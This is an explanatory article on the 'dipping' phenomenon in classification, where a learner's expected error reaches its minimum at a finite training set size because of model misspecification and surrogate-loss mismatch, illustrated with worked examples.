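# The dipping phenomenon: classifiers whose error rises with more training data

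## What is dipping, and how does it differ from other ways in which more data can hurt?

Dipping occurs when a classifier's average error reaches its lowest point after training on a limited number of examples, then rises as more are added and never returns to that minimum. Marco Loog and Robert Duin named the phenomenon in 2012. It can happen even when all the examples are correctly labeled and come from one unchanging source.

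### Classifiers and what training minimises

A classifier takes a description of an object as d numbers, called features, and returns a label. A mail filter, for example, has two labels, spam and not spam, coded as +1 and −1. A learner, or learning algorithm, takes a training set of n examples with known labels and returns one classifier from a fixed set, the hypothesis class. In the standard case, this class consists of linear classifiers, each of which computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f(x) = a·x + b, and outputs its sign. With one feature, a linear classifier is a cut-off point and a choice of which side gets +1. With two features, its boundary is a straight line across a plane, and a learner limited to linear classifiers cannot return a curved boundary however much data it has.

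The error of a trained classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source as the training set. It is also called zero-one risk, because it is the average loss when a correct label counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1. The Bayes classifier has the lowest error of all possible classifiers, but even it makes mistakes when the same description occurs with both labels. The best-in-class classifier has the lowest error within the hypothesis class.

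Training a linear classifier by directly minimizing its mistakes on the training set is NP-hard in general: no known algorithm solves every instance in manageable time as the numbers of features and examples grow. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, though, linear programming will find one. The number of mistakes also gives an algorithm little guidance, because a small shift of the boundary usually moves no example across it and so leaves the count unchanged. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of the field, calls the error rate and several related measures "notoriously hard to optimize".

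Learners therefore minimise a substitute, called a surrogate loss. The common ones depend on the margin m = y·f(x), where y is the true label, so that m is positive when the classifier is right. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) lists the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), used by support vector machines; the exponential loss, exp(−m), used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost; and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), used by neural networks. The squared loss, (1 − m)², gives Fisher's linear discriminant. All four are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so an algorithm searching over linear classifiers cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. However, they weight examples differently from the error. A misclassified example with margin −3 adds 1 to the error count, but its hinge loss is 4 and its squared loss is 16. The squared loss is 4 even for a correctly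 classified example with margin +3.

A classifier's surrogate risk is its expected surrogate loss on new data. As the training set grows, the learner normally approaches the classifier in its hypothesis class with the lowest surrogate risk, called the limit classifier.

Minimising a surrogate loss instead of the error often works well. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved that when a modest margin separates two suitably regular classes, minimising a surrogate leaves negligible error on clean data, even if an adversary has mislabelled a constant fraction of the training examples. For classification-calibrated losses, which include the hinge, exponential and logistic losses, minimising the surrogate risk over all functions is also guaranteed to minimise the error. But a learner searches only its hypothesis class. If that class does not contain the function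 that minimises the surrogate risk over all functions, it is misspecified and this guarantee no longer applies.

A class can be misspecified even when it contains the Bayes classifier, because the surrogate loss depends on the size of f(x) while the error depends only on its sign. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that for any nonnegative margin loss, there is a problem where some linear predictor classifies optimally but the linear predictor with the lowest surrogate risk points in a nearly perpendicular direction.

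### The learning curve and the definition of a dip

A learning curve plots performance against training set size. (Papers on neural networks often use the same term for performance against the number of training steps, which is a different plot.) Suppose a learner A receives a training set S of n examples, drawn independently from a distribution P, and write R(A(S)) for the error of the classifier it returns. That number depends on which n examples happened to come up. Averaging over all possible training sets of size n gives the expected error:

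$$e(n) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^n}\big[R(A(S))\big]$$

Dipping concerns the expected error e(n), which averages out the luck of drawing a particular training set. Adding ten examples to one training set may raise the error simply because those ten were atypical, but that is not dipping. If e(n) rises, someone who knows only how many examples there are, not which ones, should expect to do worse with more. Experimenters cannot compute e(n) exactly on real data, so they estimate it by drawing many random training sets of each size, testing the resulting classifiers on the remaining examples, and averaging the errors.

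Now write e(∞) for the value that the curve approaches as n grows without bound. A learner dips on a problem if, for some finite training set size n₀,

$$e(n_0) < e(\infty)$$

The lowest point of the whole curve therefore lies at a finite size. The curve eventually settles close to e(∞), so only finitely many sizes can have an expected error as low as e(n₀), and one of those must be the best. For example, a hypothetical curve that falls from 0.30 to 0.12 at n = 20 and then climbs towards 0.20 has a dip. If the curve later fell again towards 0.11, it would not have a dip, however long the error had stayed high. The definition also applies to one learner on one problem, and a learner that dips on one distribution may not dip on another.

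The definition is awkward to apply to measurements because it refers to a limit. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from real datasets, describes dipping as an error rate that "worsens and does not recover". For a finite dataset, this can only mean that the error rate does not recover within the training-set sizes measured.

### The belief that more data cannot hurt, and the origin of the name

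In Loog and Viering's experience, most AI researchers expect a learner to improve with more data, at least on average. Their *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) also collects printed evidence of this belief. For instance, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write in their textbook that the curve "must start decreasing once the training set size is larger than the VC-dimension". (The VC-dimension is the largest number of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a constant term in d dimensions, it is d + 1.) Duda, Hart and Stork claim in *Pattern Classification* that the decline is steady for many real-world problems. *Learning algorithms may perform worse with increasing training set size* (2014) attributes the same belief to most practitioners, who base it on experience, simulations and theory for special cases, but argues that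 it is false.

Learning theory gives the belief some support. It puts an upper bound on how far a learner's loss can lie above the lowest loss in its class, and for a learner that minimises its training loss over a class of finite VC-dimension, this bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. But as Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) point out in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, the expected loss can still rise while the bound falls. And for a learner that minimises a surrogate loss, a bound on the surrogate risk does not even guarantee that the error will approach the lowest error in the class.

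Doubts about the belief that more data never hurts are older than the term "dipping". In *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a classification rule "smart" if its expected error never rises with the number of training examples, n, whatever the distribution. They then constructed a problem showing that the nearest neighbour rule, which gives a new example the label of the closest training example, is not smart.

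We can check this by hand on a toy problem. Suppose one example in ten sits exactly at 0 with label +1, and the others are spread uniformly between −1 and 1 with label −1. After one training example, the rule gives every new example the same label, and the expected error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. After two, it is about 0.191. The increase comes from training sets with one example of each label, where the rule on average gives the label +1 to five eighths of the interval, although only a single point should have it. With unlimited data the error goes to zero, so the rise is local and the learner does not dip.

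Devroye and his co-authors conjectured that no smart rule could also approach the lowest possible error on every distribution. Viering and Loog report that later work has disproved this. They also count a lemma about maximum likelihood estimation in the same book as a genuine case of dipping, published sixteen years before the phenomenon got that name.

In *The Dipping Phenomenon*, Loog and Duin (2012) showed that well-known linear classifiers can have their lowest expected error at a finite training set size on problems with a single feature. They named the effect after the shape of the learning curve.

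### Peaking

Peaking is the older and better-known way for a learning curve to go up. The error falls at first, climbs to a sharp maximum, and then falls again, typically reaching its lowest value only as n goes to infinity. The classic case is the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, a linear classifier that minimises the squared loss and, where many solutions fit equally well, takes the one with the smallest weights. Its error often peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features. At that size the classifier has just enough freedom to fit the training set exactly, and the peak seems to occur because small changes in the sample can move the boundary a long way, an instability that larger samples reduce.

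Peaking can occur even without misspecification, that is, when the hypothesis class contains the best possible model. In deep learning it is called double descent, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes a regime in which training a deep network on more data makes it perform worse. If a plot ends while the error is still rising toward the peak, peaking looks just like dipping, and the only way to distinguish them is to train on larger sets.

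### Learners judged by the loss they minimise

A learning curve can also rise when a learner is evaluated on new data by the same loss it minimises on the training set. Loog and colleagues studied such learners and call one risk monotone if its expected loss with n + 1 examples is never higher than with n. Linear learners without a constant term are not risk monotone under the squared, absolute or hinge loss. For any n, however large, there is a distribution on which one more example raises the expected loss. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, does not always prevent this. In one of their experiments, a curve that fell steadily without regularisation rose when a small penalty was added.

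Loog and Viering's oddest curve comes from regression with the absolute loss. The learner fits y = hx, with a single slope h, to data containing two kinds of pair: (1, 1) with probability 0.1 and (0.1, 1) otherwise. A slope of 1 fits the rare pair exactly and has an expected loss of 0.81; a slope of 10 fits the common pair exactly and has an expected loss of 0.90. Training gives slope 1 if rare pairs make up at least one eleventh of the training set, and slope 10 otherwise. At n = 11, one rare pair is enough for slope 1, which happens with probability 0.69. At n = 12 it takes two, and the probability drops to 0.34, so the twelfth example raises the expected loss from about 0.838 to 0.869. The loss rises again at the 23rd example, the 34th and so on, producing a sawtooth curve. Loog and Viering report that these rises and falls never stop. They do shrink, because the share of rare pairs settles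 at one tenth, above the one-eleventh threshold, and the expected loss approaches 0.81.

The curve is not a dip because no slope does better than 0.81 on this problem. For any n, the learner returns a member of its hypothesis class, so its expected loss cannot be below the lowest risk in the class. Under the usual conditions, a learner that minimises its training loss approaches that lowest risk as n grows. Its curve may rise and fall on the way, but it cannot end above an earlier point. A learner trained on a surrogate loss also cannot have a lower error than the best classifier in its class, but it converges to the classifier with the lowest surrogate risk, whose error can be well above that minimum.

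## How does a dip arise in the simplest classifier?

A learner with a single adjustable number can produce a dip. The problem below, which is not taken from any paper, uses round numbers so that a reader can check the whole learning curve by hand. All of its values follow from three probabilities.

### One weight and three kinds of example

Labels y are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The single feature is x = yz, where z is drawn independently of the label and equals 1 with probability 0.80, −1 with probability 0.19 and −1000 with probability 0.01. So x equals the label in 80% of examples and has the opposite sign in the other 20%. We call examples with z = −1000 rare and all others ordinary.

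The learner fits f(x) = wx by least squares and predicts the sign of f(x). Its error depends only on whether w is positive or negative:

| z | Share of examples | What they look like | Positive w | Negative w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | x = 1 with label +1, or x = −1 with label −1 | right | wrong |
| −1 | 19% | x = −1 with label +1, or x = 1 with label −1 | wrong | right |
| −1000 | 1% | x = −1000 with label +1, or x = 1000 with label −1 | wrong | right |

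Any positive w therefore has an error of 0.20 and is a best-in-class classifier, while any negative w has an error of 0.80. The Bayes classifier has an error of 0.19. It predicts the sign of x when x is 1 or −1 and the opposite sign when x is 1000 or −1000, which no single w can do. Adding a constant term would not reduce the lowest error in the class below 0.20, and the constant would tend to zero because the problem is symmetric.

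Least squares chooses the w that minimises the sum of (y − wx)² over the training set. Since y² = 1, each term equals (1 − wyx)², and yx is just z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i y_i x_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{\sum_i z_i}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

The denominator is always positive, so w has the same sign as the sum of the z values. Each ordinary example moves that sum up or down by one unit, and each rare example moves it down by a thousand units.

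### The learning curve

With fewer than 1,000 examples, one rare example settles the vote, because even if all the others vote for a positive w they cannot reach a thousand. So w is positive only if the training set contains no rare example and most of the ordinary ones have z = 1. For odd n, which rules out ties, the probability of this is

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.80^{k}\, 0.19^{\,n-k}$$

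and the expected error is

$$e(n) = 0.20\,P_n + 0.80\,(1 - P_n) = 0.80 - 0.60\,P_n$$

For n = 3, the probability that all three examples have z = 1 is 0.512, and the probability that two have z = 1 and one has z = −1 is 3 × 0.64 × 0.19 = 0.365. These sum to 0.877, so the expected error is 0.80 − 0.60 × 0.877 = 0.274. The other rows are calculated the same way. The third column assumes that the training set has no rare example, and the last column gives the expected squared loss on new data, averaged over training sets.

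| n | Chance of no rare example | Chance that ordinary examples vote for positive w | Chance of positive w | Expected error | Expected squared risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.320 | 9,913 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.904 | 0.877 | 0.274 | 5,703 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.902 | 0.259 | 4,803 |
| 7 | 0.932 | 0.971 | 0.905 | 0.257 | 4,377 |
| 9 | 0.914 | 0.984 | 0.898 | 0.261 | 4,110 |
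| 25 | 0.778 | 1.000 | 0.778 | 0.333 | 3,156 |
| 101 | 0.362 | 1.000 | 0.362 | 0.583 | 1,403 |
| 301 | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.049 | 0.771 | 187 |
| limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.991 |

Expected error is lowest at n = 7, even if ties at even n are broken at random. With 23 or more examples, the learner does worse on average than with a single example, and with 69 or more it does worse than a coin toss.

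As n grows, the ordinary examples become more likely to produce a correct majority, but a rare example also becomes more likely to appear. One ordinary example in five votes the wrong way, but a majority of seven is right 97% of the time. Further improvement is limited because a probability cannot rise above 1, while each added example has the same 1% chance of being rare. Going from five examples to seven multiplies the chance of a correct majority by 1.024 and the chance of having no rare example by 0.980, so the chance of a positive w rises slightly. Going from seven to nine, the factors are 1.013 and 0.980, so the chance of a positive w starts to fall.

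The smooth rise in the table is an average that no single learner follows. As a learner receives examples one at a time, its error usually settles at 0.20 after the first few, then jumps to 0.80 when a rare example arrives. About half the time, this happens within the first 69 examples. After that, the error almost never comes back down. To outvote one rare example, the ordinary ones need a lead of more than a thousand, which takes over 1,600 examples on average, and by then about 16 more rare ones will have arrived. Averaged over all examples, ordinary votes add 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61 per example to the sum, while rare ones add −10.

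A thousand units is an extreme distance, but the dip also occurs at much shorter ones. If the rare examples lie at distance D, the average vote is 0.61 − 0.01D, which is negative for any D above 61. At D = 100, the learning curve matches the one for D = 1,000 up to n = 100, then approaches the same limit of 0.80 more slowly.

At D = 50, a single rare example still outvotes up to 49 others, so the curve matches the table up to n = 49, where the expected error has risen to 0.433. But the average vote is now +0.11, so with enough data the ordinary examples outvote the rare ones. The expected error then falls back to about 0.21 around n = 10,000 and continues towards 0.20, so the rise is temporary and does not count as a dip.

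### The squared loss improves while the error gets worse

The training itself works as intended. The last column of the table shows the squared loss, which least squares minimises, and it falls with each increase in training data, even where the error rises.

To see why the two measures disagree, take a training set of five in which four examples have z = 1 and one has z = −1. Least squares gives w = 3/5 = 0.6, which has the lowest error in the class. Its squared risk is

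$$0.80 \times 0.4^2 + 0.19 \times 1.6^2 + 0.01 \times 601^2 \approx 3{,}613$$

Almost all of this comes from the last term. At x = 1000 the fitted function returns 600 where the label is −1, so the squared loss there is 601².

The limit classifier has w equal to the mean of z divided by the mean of z², which is −9.39 / 10,000.99, or about −0.00094. At x = 1000 it returns −0.94, close to the label. At x = 1 it returns −0.00094, so the squared loss there is almost exactly 1 whichever label is correct. The classifier's overall squared risk is about 0.991. But the predicted label depends only on the sign of the output, and at x = 1, where 99% of new examples fall, that sign is wrong for 80 of every 99 examples.

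The squared risk of any w is 1 + 18.78w + 10,000.99w², which is above 1 for every positive w, however small. Returning 0 everywhere gives exactly 1. So every classifier with an error of 0.20 has a higher squared risk than a function that makes no prediction. The limit classifier's squared risk is lower than that function's by less than 1%, but its error is 0.80 instead of 0.20.

### A class with neighbours on both sides

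Rare, distant examples make a dip easy to produce, but Loog and Duin's original problem produces one without them. It has one feature and two equally common classes. One class forms a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster. The other is split evenly between two clusters, one on each side of the first. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it does best with that cut-off between the central cluster and one of its neighbours. It then misclassifies the other neighbour, which contains a quarter of all examples.

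Loog and Duin explain the dip with the nearest mean classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and gives a new example the label of the closer average. With one feature, the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. Suppose the training set has one example from each class. The example from the central class will lie near the centre and the example from the split class near one of the outer clusters, so the cut-off usually falls in the gap between them, which is the best place for it. The expected error is then around 0.25. With a large training set, the examples from the two outer clusters balance, and the average of the split class also lies near the centre. The cut-off then runs through the middle of the central cluster, half of each class is on the wrong side, and the error approaches 0.5.

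If the central cluster is at 0, the outer ones are at −1 and 1, each has a standard deviation of 0.2, and both classes supply equally many training examples, the expected error of the nearest mean classifier is about 0.27 with one example per class, 0.40 with ten, 0.46 with a hundred and 0.49 with a thousand. Most of the increase comes early and the rest is slow, because the cut-off's distance from the centre shrinks like one over the square root of the training set size. That distance is typically about 0.16 with ten examples per class, already less than one standard deviation, and about 0.05 with a hundred.

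With perfect symmetry, the two averages coincide in the limit, and only leftover noise decides which side gets which label. Loog and Duin say that a dip requires neither this symmetry nor the Gaussian shape, and a small change to the numbers above confirms the point about symmetry. If 60% of the split class is in the right-hand cluster and 40% in the left, its average is 0.2, the limit cut-off is 0.1, and the limit error is 0.35. The expected error with one example from each class is lower, at 0.26.

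Loog and Duin also tested this experimentally, training three linear classifiers (nearest mean, Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression) on 2 to 4,096 examples and averaging the error over 1,000 repetitions. All three dipped, so the effect is not limited to the nearest mean rule, which does not minimise a loss on its predictions.

In their review, Viering and Loog list four standard linear learners that dip on this one-feature problem: the support vector machine, logistic regression, the pseudo-Fisher discriminant and linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian and assumes that all classes have the same spread. They illustrate the dip with a sample of two points, from which a learner can obtain the linear classifier with the lowest error. With unlimited data, the boundary ends up around x = 0, far from its best position.

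With squared loss, adding a third training example can raise the error. Suppose each cluster is a single point, with the central class at 0 labelled −1 and the split class at −1 and 1 labelled +1. From one example at 0 and one at 1, least squares fits the line f(x) = 2x − 1 exactly, which puts the cut-off at 0.5 and gives an error of 0.25. If an example from the cluster at −1 is added, the two outer examples pull the slope equally in opposite directions. The best fit is then the flat line f(x) = 1/3, which labels every new example +1 and has an error of 0.5.

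The same calculation over the whole distribution shows why more data do not bring the good line back. At x = −1 the line 2x − 1 returns −3 where the label is +1, for a squared loss of 16. A quarter of all examples are there, so the squared risk is 4, although the line fits the other three quarters perfectly. Returning 0 everywhere has a squared risk of 1. As in the one-weight example, the squared loss heavily penalises the better classifier for examples far on the wrong side of its boundary. Here, though, those examples make up 25% of the data and lie no further from the centre than the ones it gets right, so an analyst looking for outliers would find none to remove.

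### Dips at larger sizes and with curved boundaries

In the problem with the split class, the nearest mean classifier performs best with the smallest possible training set. Loog and Duin's second example shows that dipping can also occur with samples large enough to be used in practice. It has two features, with one class in a Gaussian cluster in the middle and the other spread around it in a noisy ring. The classes are again equally common, and the learner is still the nearest mean classifier.

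When the ring is large, a very small training set is no longer ideal. Take a ring of radius 20 around a cluster with a standard deviation of 1. With one example from each class, the average of the ring class is a point on the ring itself, and the boundary is a straight line about 10 units from the centre, which mislabels two thirds of the ring. With more examples, the average of the ring class moves inward, and so does the line. At eight examples per class, the line is typically about 3.5 units from the centre, where it correctly labels about 44% of the ring and almost all of the cluster. The error keeps falling until the line reaches the cluster, and then it rises, because moving the line further inward can correctly label at most a few more percent of the ring but can mislabel up to half of the cluster.

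Loog and Duin measured the lowest error at 16 training examples for this radius and a noise level of 1 on the ring. A larger ring delays the dip because the average has to move further before the line cuts into the cluster. They conclude that adjusting the radius can put the dip anywhere along the learning curve. So an error curve that falls steadily over the measured range may still rise with more data.

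Their last example uses quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits each class a Gaussian with its own spread and can therefore draw curved boundaries. With one feature, this means up to two cut-offs instead of one, which is enough for the original problem. The split class has a much larger spread than the central one, so the method places a cut-off on each side of the centre, and with the numbers used above its limit error would be only about 0.03. Loog and Duin therefore rearranged the clusters, and quadratic discriminant analysis dips on the new problem as well. With large samples, its boundary settles close to the middle and the error comes close to the worst case, slightly under 0.5. With small samples, the boundary is further from the middle and the average error is lower.

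## Why does the fitted classifier move away from the one with the lowest error?

As the training set grows, the fitted classifier converges to a limit that may not have the lowest error in its class. When the training set is small, the fitted classifier varies widely from one sample to another and sometimes lands near the best classifier in the class. More data reduces this variation and keeps the fitted classifier close to the limit, even when the limit has high error.

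### What a misspecified fit converges to

Statisticians ran into this problem in maximum likelihood estimation, which picks from a family of probability distributions the one that makes the observed data most probable. The classical theory assumes that the family contains the distribution that produced the data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) drops that assumption. The estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but this limit may not be the right value for the quantity the researcher cares about. White credits Berk and Huber with considering this case first.

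A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), gives the core of the argument. Let g be the true distribution and f(x|θ) the member of the family with parameter θ. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood at θ approaches its expected value under g, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f(X|\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta), \qquad D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\log \frac{g(X)}{f(X|\theta)}\right]$$

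The first part does not depend on θ. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising this divergence. If a single value θ* minimises it, the estimate converges to θ* under some regularity conditions.

The closest model in this sense can still be of little use. The split class from the previous section has 60% of its examples around 1 and 40% around −1. The single Gaussian closest to it has the same mean and variance as the class, so it peaks at 0.2, where the class has almost no examples. With more data, the peak of the Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood tends to get closer to 0.2.

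The same reasoning applies to surrogate losses. For any fixed classifier, its average loss on the training set approaches its surrogate risk as n grows. So the classifier that minimises the average loss approaches the one that minimises the surrogate risk, provided that this second minimiser is unique and the class is not too rich.

A misspecified model trades accuracy in some regions of the feature space for accuracy in others, and the balance depends on how many examples each region supplies. If the class contains the function that is best at every x, the same function is best however the examples are spread. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* considers samples whose features follow a different distribution from the population of interest. For a misspecified model, the best weight for each example in a large sample is the ratio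 of the two feature densities at that point. Reweighting matters because it changes the function that the fit converges to as the sample grows.

Training succeeds by the measure it optimizes, the surrogate loss. Loog, Krijthe and Jensen (2015) argue in *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* that a lower surrogate loss on new data means a better fit, in the sense that the parameters are closer to the ones that training aims at. A lower error rate does not guarantee this. They compared the two measures on eight real datasets, starting with a small labelled training set and adding as many as 2,048 unlabelled examples. One family of learners used the unlabelled examples to correct its estimates of the class averages and, in linear discriminant analysis, of the spread. For these learners, the expected log-likelihood improved in all 24 comparisons, though less convincingly in one or two. The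 error got significantly worse in at least 3 of the 16 comparisons that used the nearest mean classifier. Because the extra examples had no labels, this is not a test for dipping, but it does show that the surrogate loss can improve on real data while the error rate gets worse.

### The two conditions

A learner's expected error cannot be below the lowest error in its hypothesis class, so dipping can occur only if the classifier the learner approaches as training data grows has a higher error than the best classifier in the class.

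According to Viering and Loog, this happens only if the problem is misspecified and the learner optimises something other than the measure on the vertical axis of the learning curve. They call the second condition objective misspecification; it is called "mismatch" here. Mismatch is normal in classification. In the classifier dips that Loog and Viering survey, the curve shows the error, but training optimised the hinge loss, the squared loss or a likelihood.

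If the learner instead minimises the number of mistakes on the training set, the mismatch disappears, and for a class with finite VC-dimension the error approaches the lowest in the class as the training set grows. The curve also cannot dip if we train on the surrogate loss and plot that same loss, as with the squared risk in the one-weight problem of the previous section.

If the mismatch remains but the model is not misspecified, training converges to a function whose surrogate risk is the lowest of any function. If the loss is also classification-calibrated, e(∞) is the Bayes error, and no classifier can have a lower error at any n. Viering and Loog note that consistent learners, whose error approaches the Bayes error, therefore cannot dip.

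"Misspecified" has a stricter meaning elsewhere in statistics. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) calls a model well-specified if its family contains the true data-generating distribution. By that standard, least squares classification is always misspecified when we read it as maximum likelihood with Gaussian noise, because a label that takes only the values +1 and −1 cannot be Gaussian. But a weaker condition is enough to rule out a dip, namely that the average label at each x is linear in x. This average minimises the squared risk and is positive exactly where +1 is the more likely label, so linear least squares then converges to the Bayes classifier even though the noise model is wrong.

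### What calibration guarantees

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, define calibration one point at a time. Fix a value of x and let η be the probability that its label is +1. If the classifier returns the number α there, its expected loss is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

where φ is the surrogate loss as a function of the margin. Write H(η) for the lowest value this can take, and H⁻(η) for the lowest value it can take when α is zero or has the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η is not exactly one half. So wherever one label is likelier than the other, favouring the less likely one must cost strictly more than the best available output. For a convex loss the test is short: φ must have a derivative at 0, and that derivative must be negative.

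For the squared loss, the best output is α = 2η − 1, with an expected loss of 1 − (2η − 1)². The best output without the right sign is 0, with an expected loss of 1. At η = 0.8, for example, the best output is 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.64. The two expected losses differ by (2η − 1)², which is positive unless η is one half, so the squared loss is calibrated.

Bartlett and colleagues turn this pointwise property into a statement about whole classifiers. Let R(f) be the error of f, R_φ(f) its surrogate risk, and R* and R*_φ the lowest values of each over all functions. Then

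$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

where ψ is a function that depends only on the loss. For the squared loss ψ(θ) = θ², so a classifier whose squared risk is within 0.01 of the minimum has an error within 0.1 of the Bayes error. If the loss is calibrated, driving the right-hand side to zero also drives the excess error to zero. Zhang had earlier proved a comparison of this kind for convex losses under stronger conditions.

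The inequality holds for every f, including linear ones. A restricted class breaks the second step, driving the right-hand side to zero. The excess surrogate risk of a trained classifier is the sum of two terms:

$$R_\varphi(\hat f) - R_\varphi^* = \Big(R_\varphi(\hat f) - \inf_{f\in F} R_\varphi(f)\Big) + \Big(\inf_{f\in F} R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\Big)$$

The first bracket is the estimation error, which more data removes. The second is the difference between the lowest surrogate risk in the class F and the lowest over all functions. It doesn't depend on n, so more data doesn't change it.

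In the one-weight problem, the limit classifier is almost as bad as its surrogate risk allows. Its squared risk is 0.991, and the lowest squared risk over all functions is about 0.614. The second bracket is therefore 0.377, so the inequality permits an excess error of up to √0.377 ≈ 0.614. The actual excess is 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61.

If the training loss is not calibrated to the error rate, a learner can dip even when its class is not misspecified. For example, a mail filter that sees no features must give every message the same label. The class contains both possible filters, one that marks everything as spam and one that lets everything through. Seventy per cent of the mail is spam, and the training loss weights a good message marked as spam ten times as heavily as spam let through. With one training example, the learner copies its label, for an expected error of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With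 unlimited data, it lets everything through, for an error of 0.70. The filter's owner may be happy with this because they also consider losing good mail worse than receiving spam, but the learning curve dips because the error rate counts both mistakes equally.

### Why a linear Bayes boundary is not enough

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) observe in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that calibration is relevant only when the hypothesis class contains the Bayes predictor, which for linear prediction means that the Bayes predictor is exactly linear. A problem with three values of x, again not from any paper, shows that a linear learner can move away from the lowest-error classifier even when a straight boundary is optimal. Half of the examples are at x = 0 with label −1, 40% are at x = 1 with label +1, and 10% are at x = 20, also with label +1.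 Any cut-off between 0 and 1 classifies every example correctly.

Least squares with a constant term does not produce any of these cut-offs, even with unlimited data. The table compares its fit with the line 2x − 1, which classifies every point correctly.

| x | Label | Share | Output of 2x − 1 | Squared loss | Output of the least squares fit | Squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
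| 0 | −1 | 50% | −1 | 0 | −0.166 | 0.695 |
| 1 | +1 | 40% | 1 | 0 | −0.097 | 1.203 |
| 20 | +1 | 10% | 39 | 1,444 | 1.219 | 0.048 |
| Average | | | | 144.4 | | 0.834 |

The fitted line is negative at x = 1, so it mislabels 40% of all examples, even though a single cut-off can classify every example correctly. The perfect line has a very large squared risk because it returns 39 at x = 20, where the label is +1. The sign is correct, but the squared loss penalizes the excess of 38 as heavily as a shortfall of 38. Flatter perfect lines have lower squared risk, but none has a squared risk below 0.842.

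A least squares line always passes through the point of averages. The average label is 0, so the line crosses zero, and puts the cut-off, at the average of x, which is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.4. If the distant examples were at D instead of 20, the cut-off would be at 0.4 + 0.1D. The classifier would then make no errors for any D between 1 and 6, but at D = 7 its error would be 0.4.

This learner dips, since its error averages about 0.15 over all training sets of five examples but approaches 0.40 as the training set grows. Of the sets of five, 55% contain examples at 0 and at 1 but none at 20, and for these least squares returns exactly 2x − 1. The rare examples agree with the rule that works for the others, unlike in the one-weight problem, where they contradicted it.

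Ben-David and colleagues also state that on linearly separable data, minimising any convex calibrated loss gives zero error. The three-point problem contradicts this for the squared loss, which is convex and is calibrated because its slope at zero is −2. The statement holds for the hinge, exponential and logistic losses, which never rise as the margin grows. On separable data, multiplying a perfect classifier by a large constant brings these losses to zero or as close as we like. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least φ(0), which is 1 for the hinge and exponential losses and about 0.69 for the logistic, so driving the surrogate risk to zero also drives the error to zero.

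That protection depends on clean labels. If the three points stay the same but 30% of the examples at x = 20 are labelled −1, the likelier label at each point does not change, so a cut-off between 0 and 1 is still the Bayes classifier, now with an error of 0.03. The line 2x − 1 has a hinge loss of 40 on each of these examples, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.3 × 40 = 1.2. The line −1 + 0.1x has the lowest hinge risk, 0.82, but its cut-off is at x = 10, so it mislabels every example at x = 1 and has an error of 0.43. The logistic and exponential losses are not generally immune either, because *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* shows that the nearly perpendicular predictors exist for every nonnegative margin loss.

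Both versions are misspecified even though the Bayes boundary is linear. For the squared loss with clean labels, the function with the lowest surrogate risk returns −1, 1 and 1 at the three points, and no straight line takes those values.

### Why the two conditions do not guarantee a dip

A learner can satisfy both conditions and still improve steadily towards its limit. Whether it does so for large n depends on the shape of the error around the limit classifier. Fukunaga and Hayes (1988), in *Statistical Classifier Design and Evaluation*, assumed unbiased estimates, expanded functions of the estimated parameters to second order, and applied the result to the performance of linear and quadratic classifiers. The calculation below keeps the bias and applies the expansion to dipping, a step not taken from any paper.

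Suppose that one number t, such as a cut-off, describes the classifier. Let R(t) be its error, t_s the value that minimises the surrogate risk, and t̂ the value fitted to n examples. Near t_s,

$$R(\hat t) \approx R(t_s) + R'(t_s)(\hat t - t_s) + \tfrac{1}{2}R''(t_s)(\hat t - t_s)^2$$

In regular problems the bias of t̂, its average distance from t_s, is about b/n, and its variance about v/n. Averaging over training sets gives

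$$e(n) \approx R(t_s) + \frac{1}{n}\left[R'(t_s)\,b + \frac{R''(t_s)\,v}{2}\right]$$

The squared bias is of order 1/n² and can be ignored. Stanford's notes derive the variance for maximum likelihood by expanding the derivative of the log-likelihood around the limit. The same steps for a surrogate loss ℓ with surrogate risk S give v = Var[ℓ′(t_s)] / S″(t_s)², where primes denote derivatives with respect to t.

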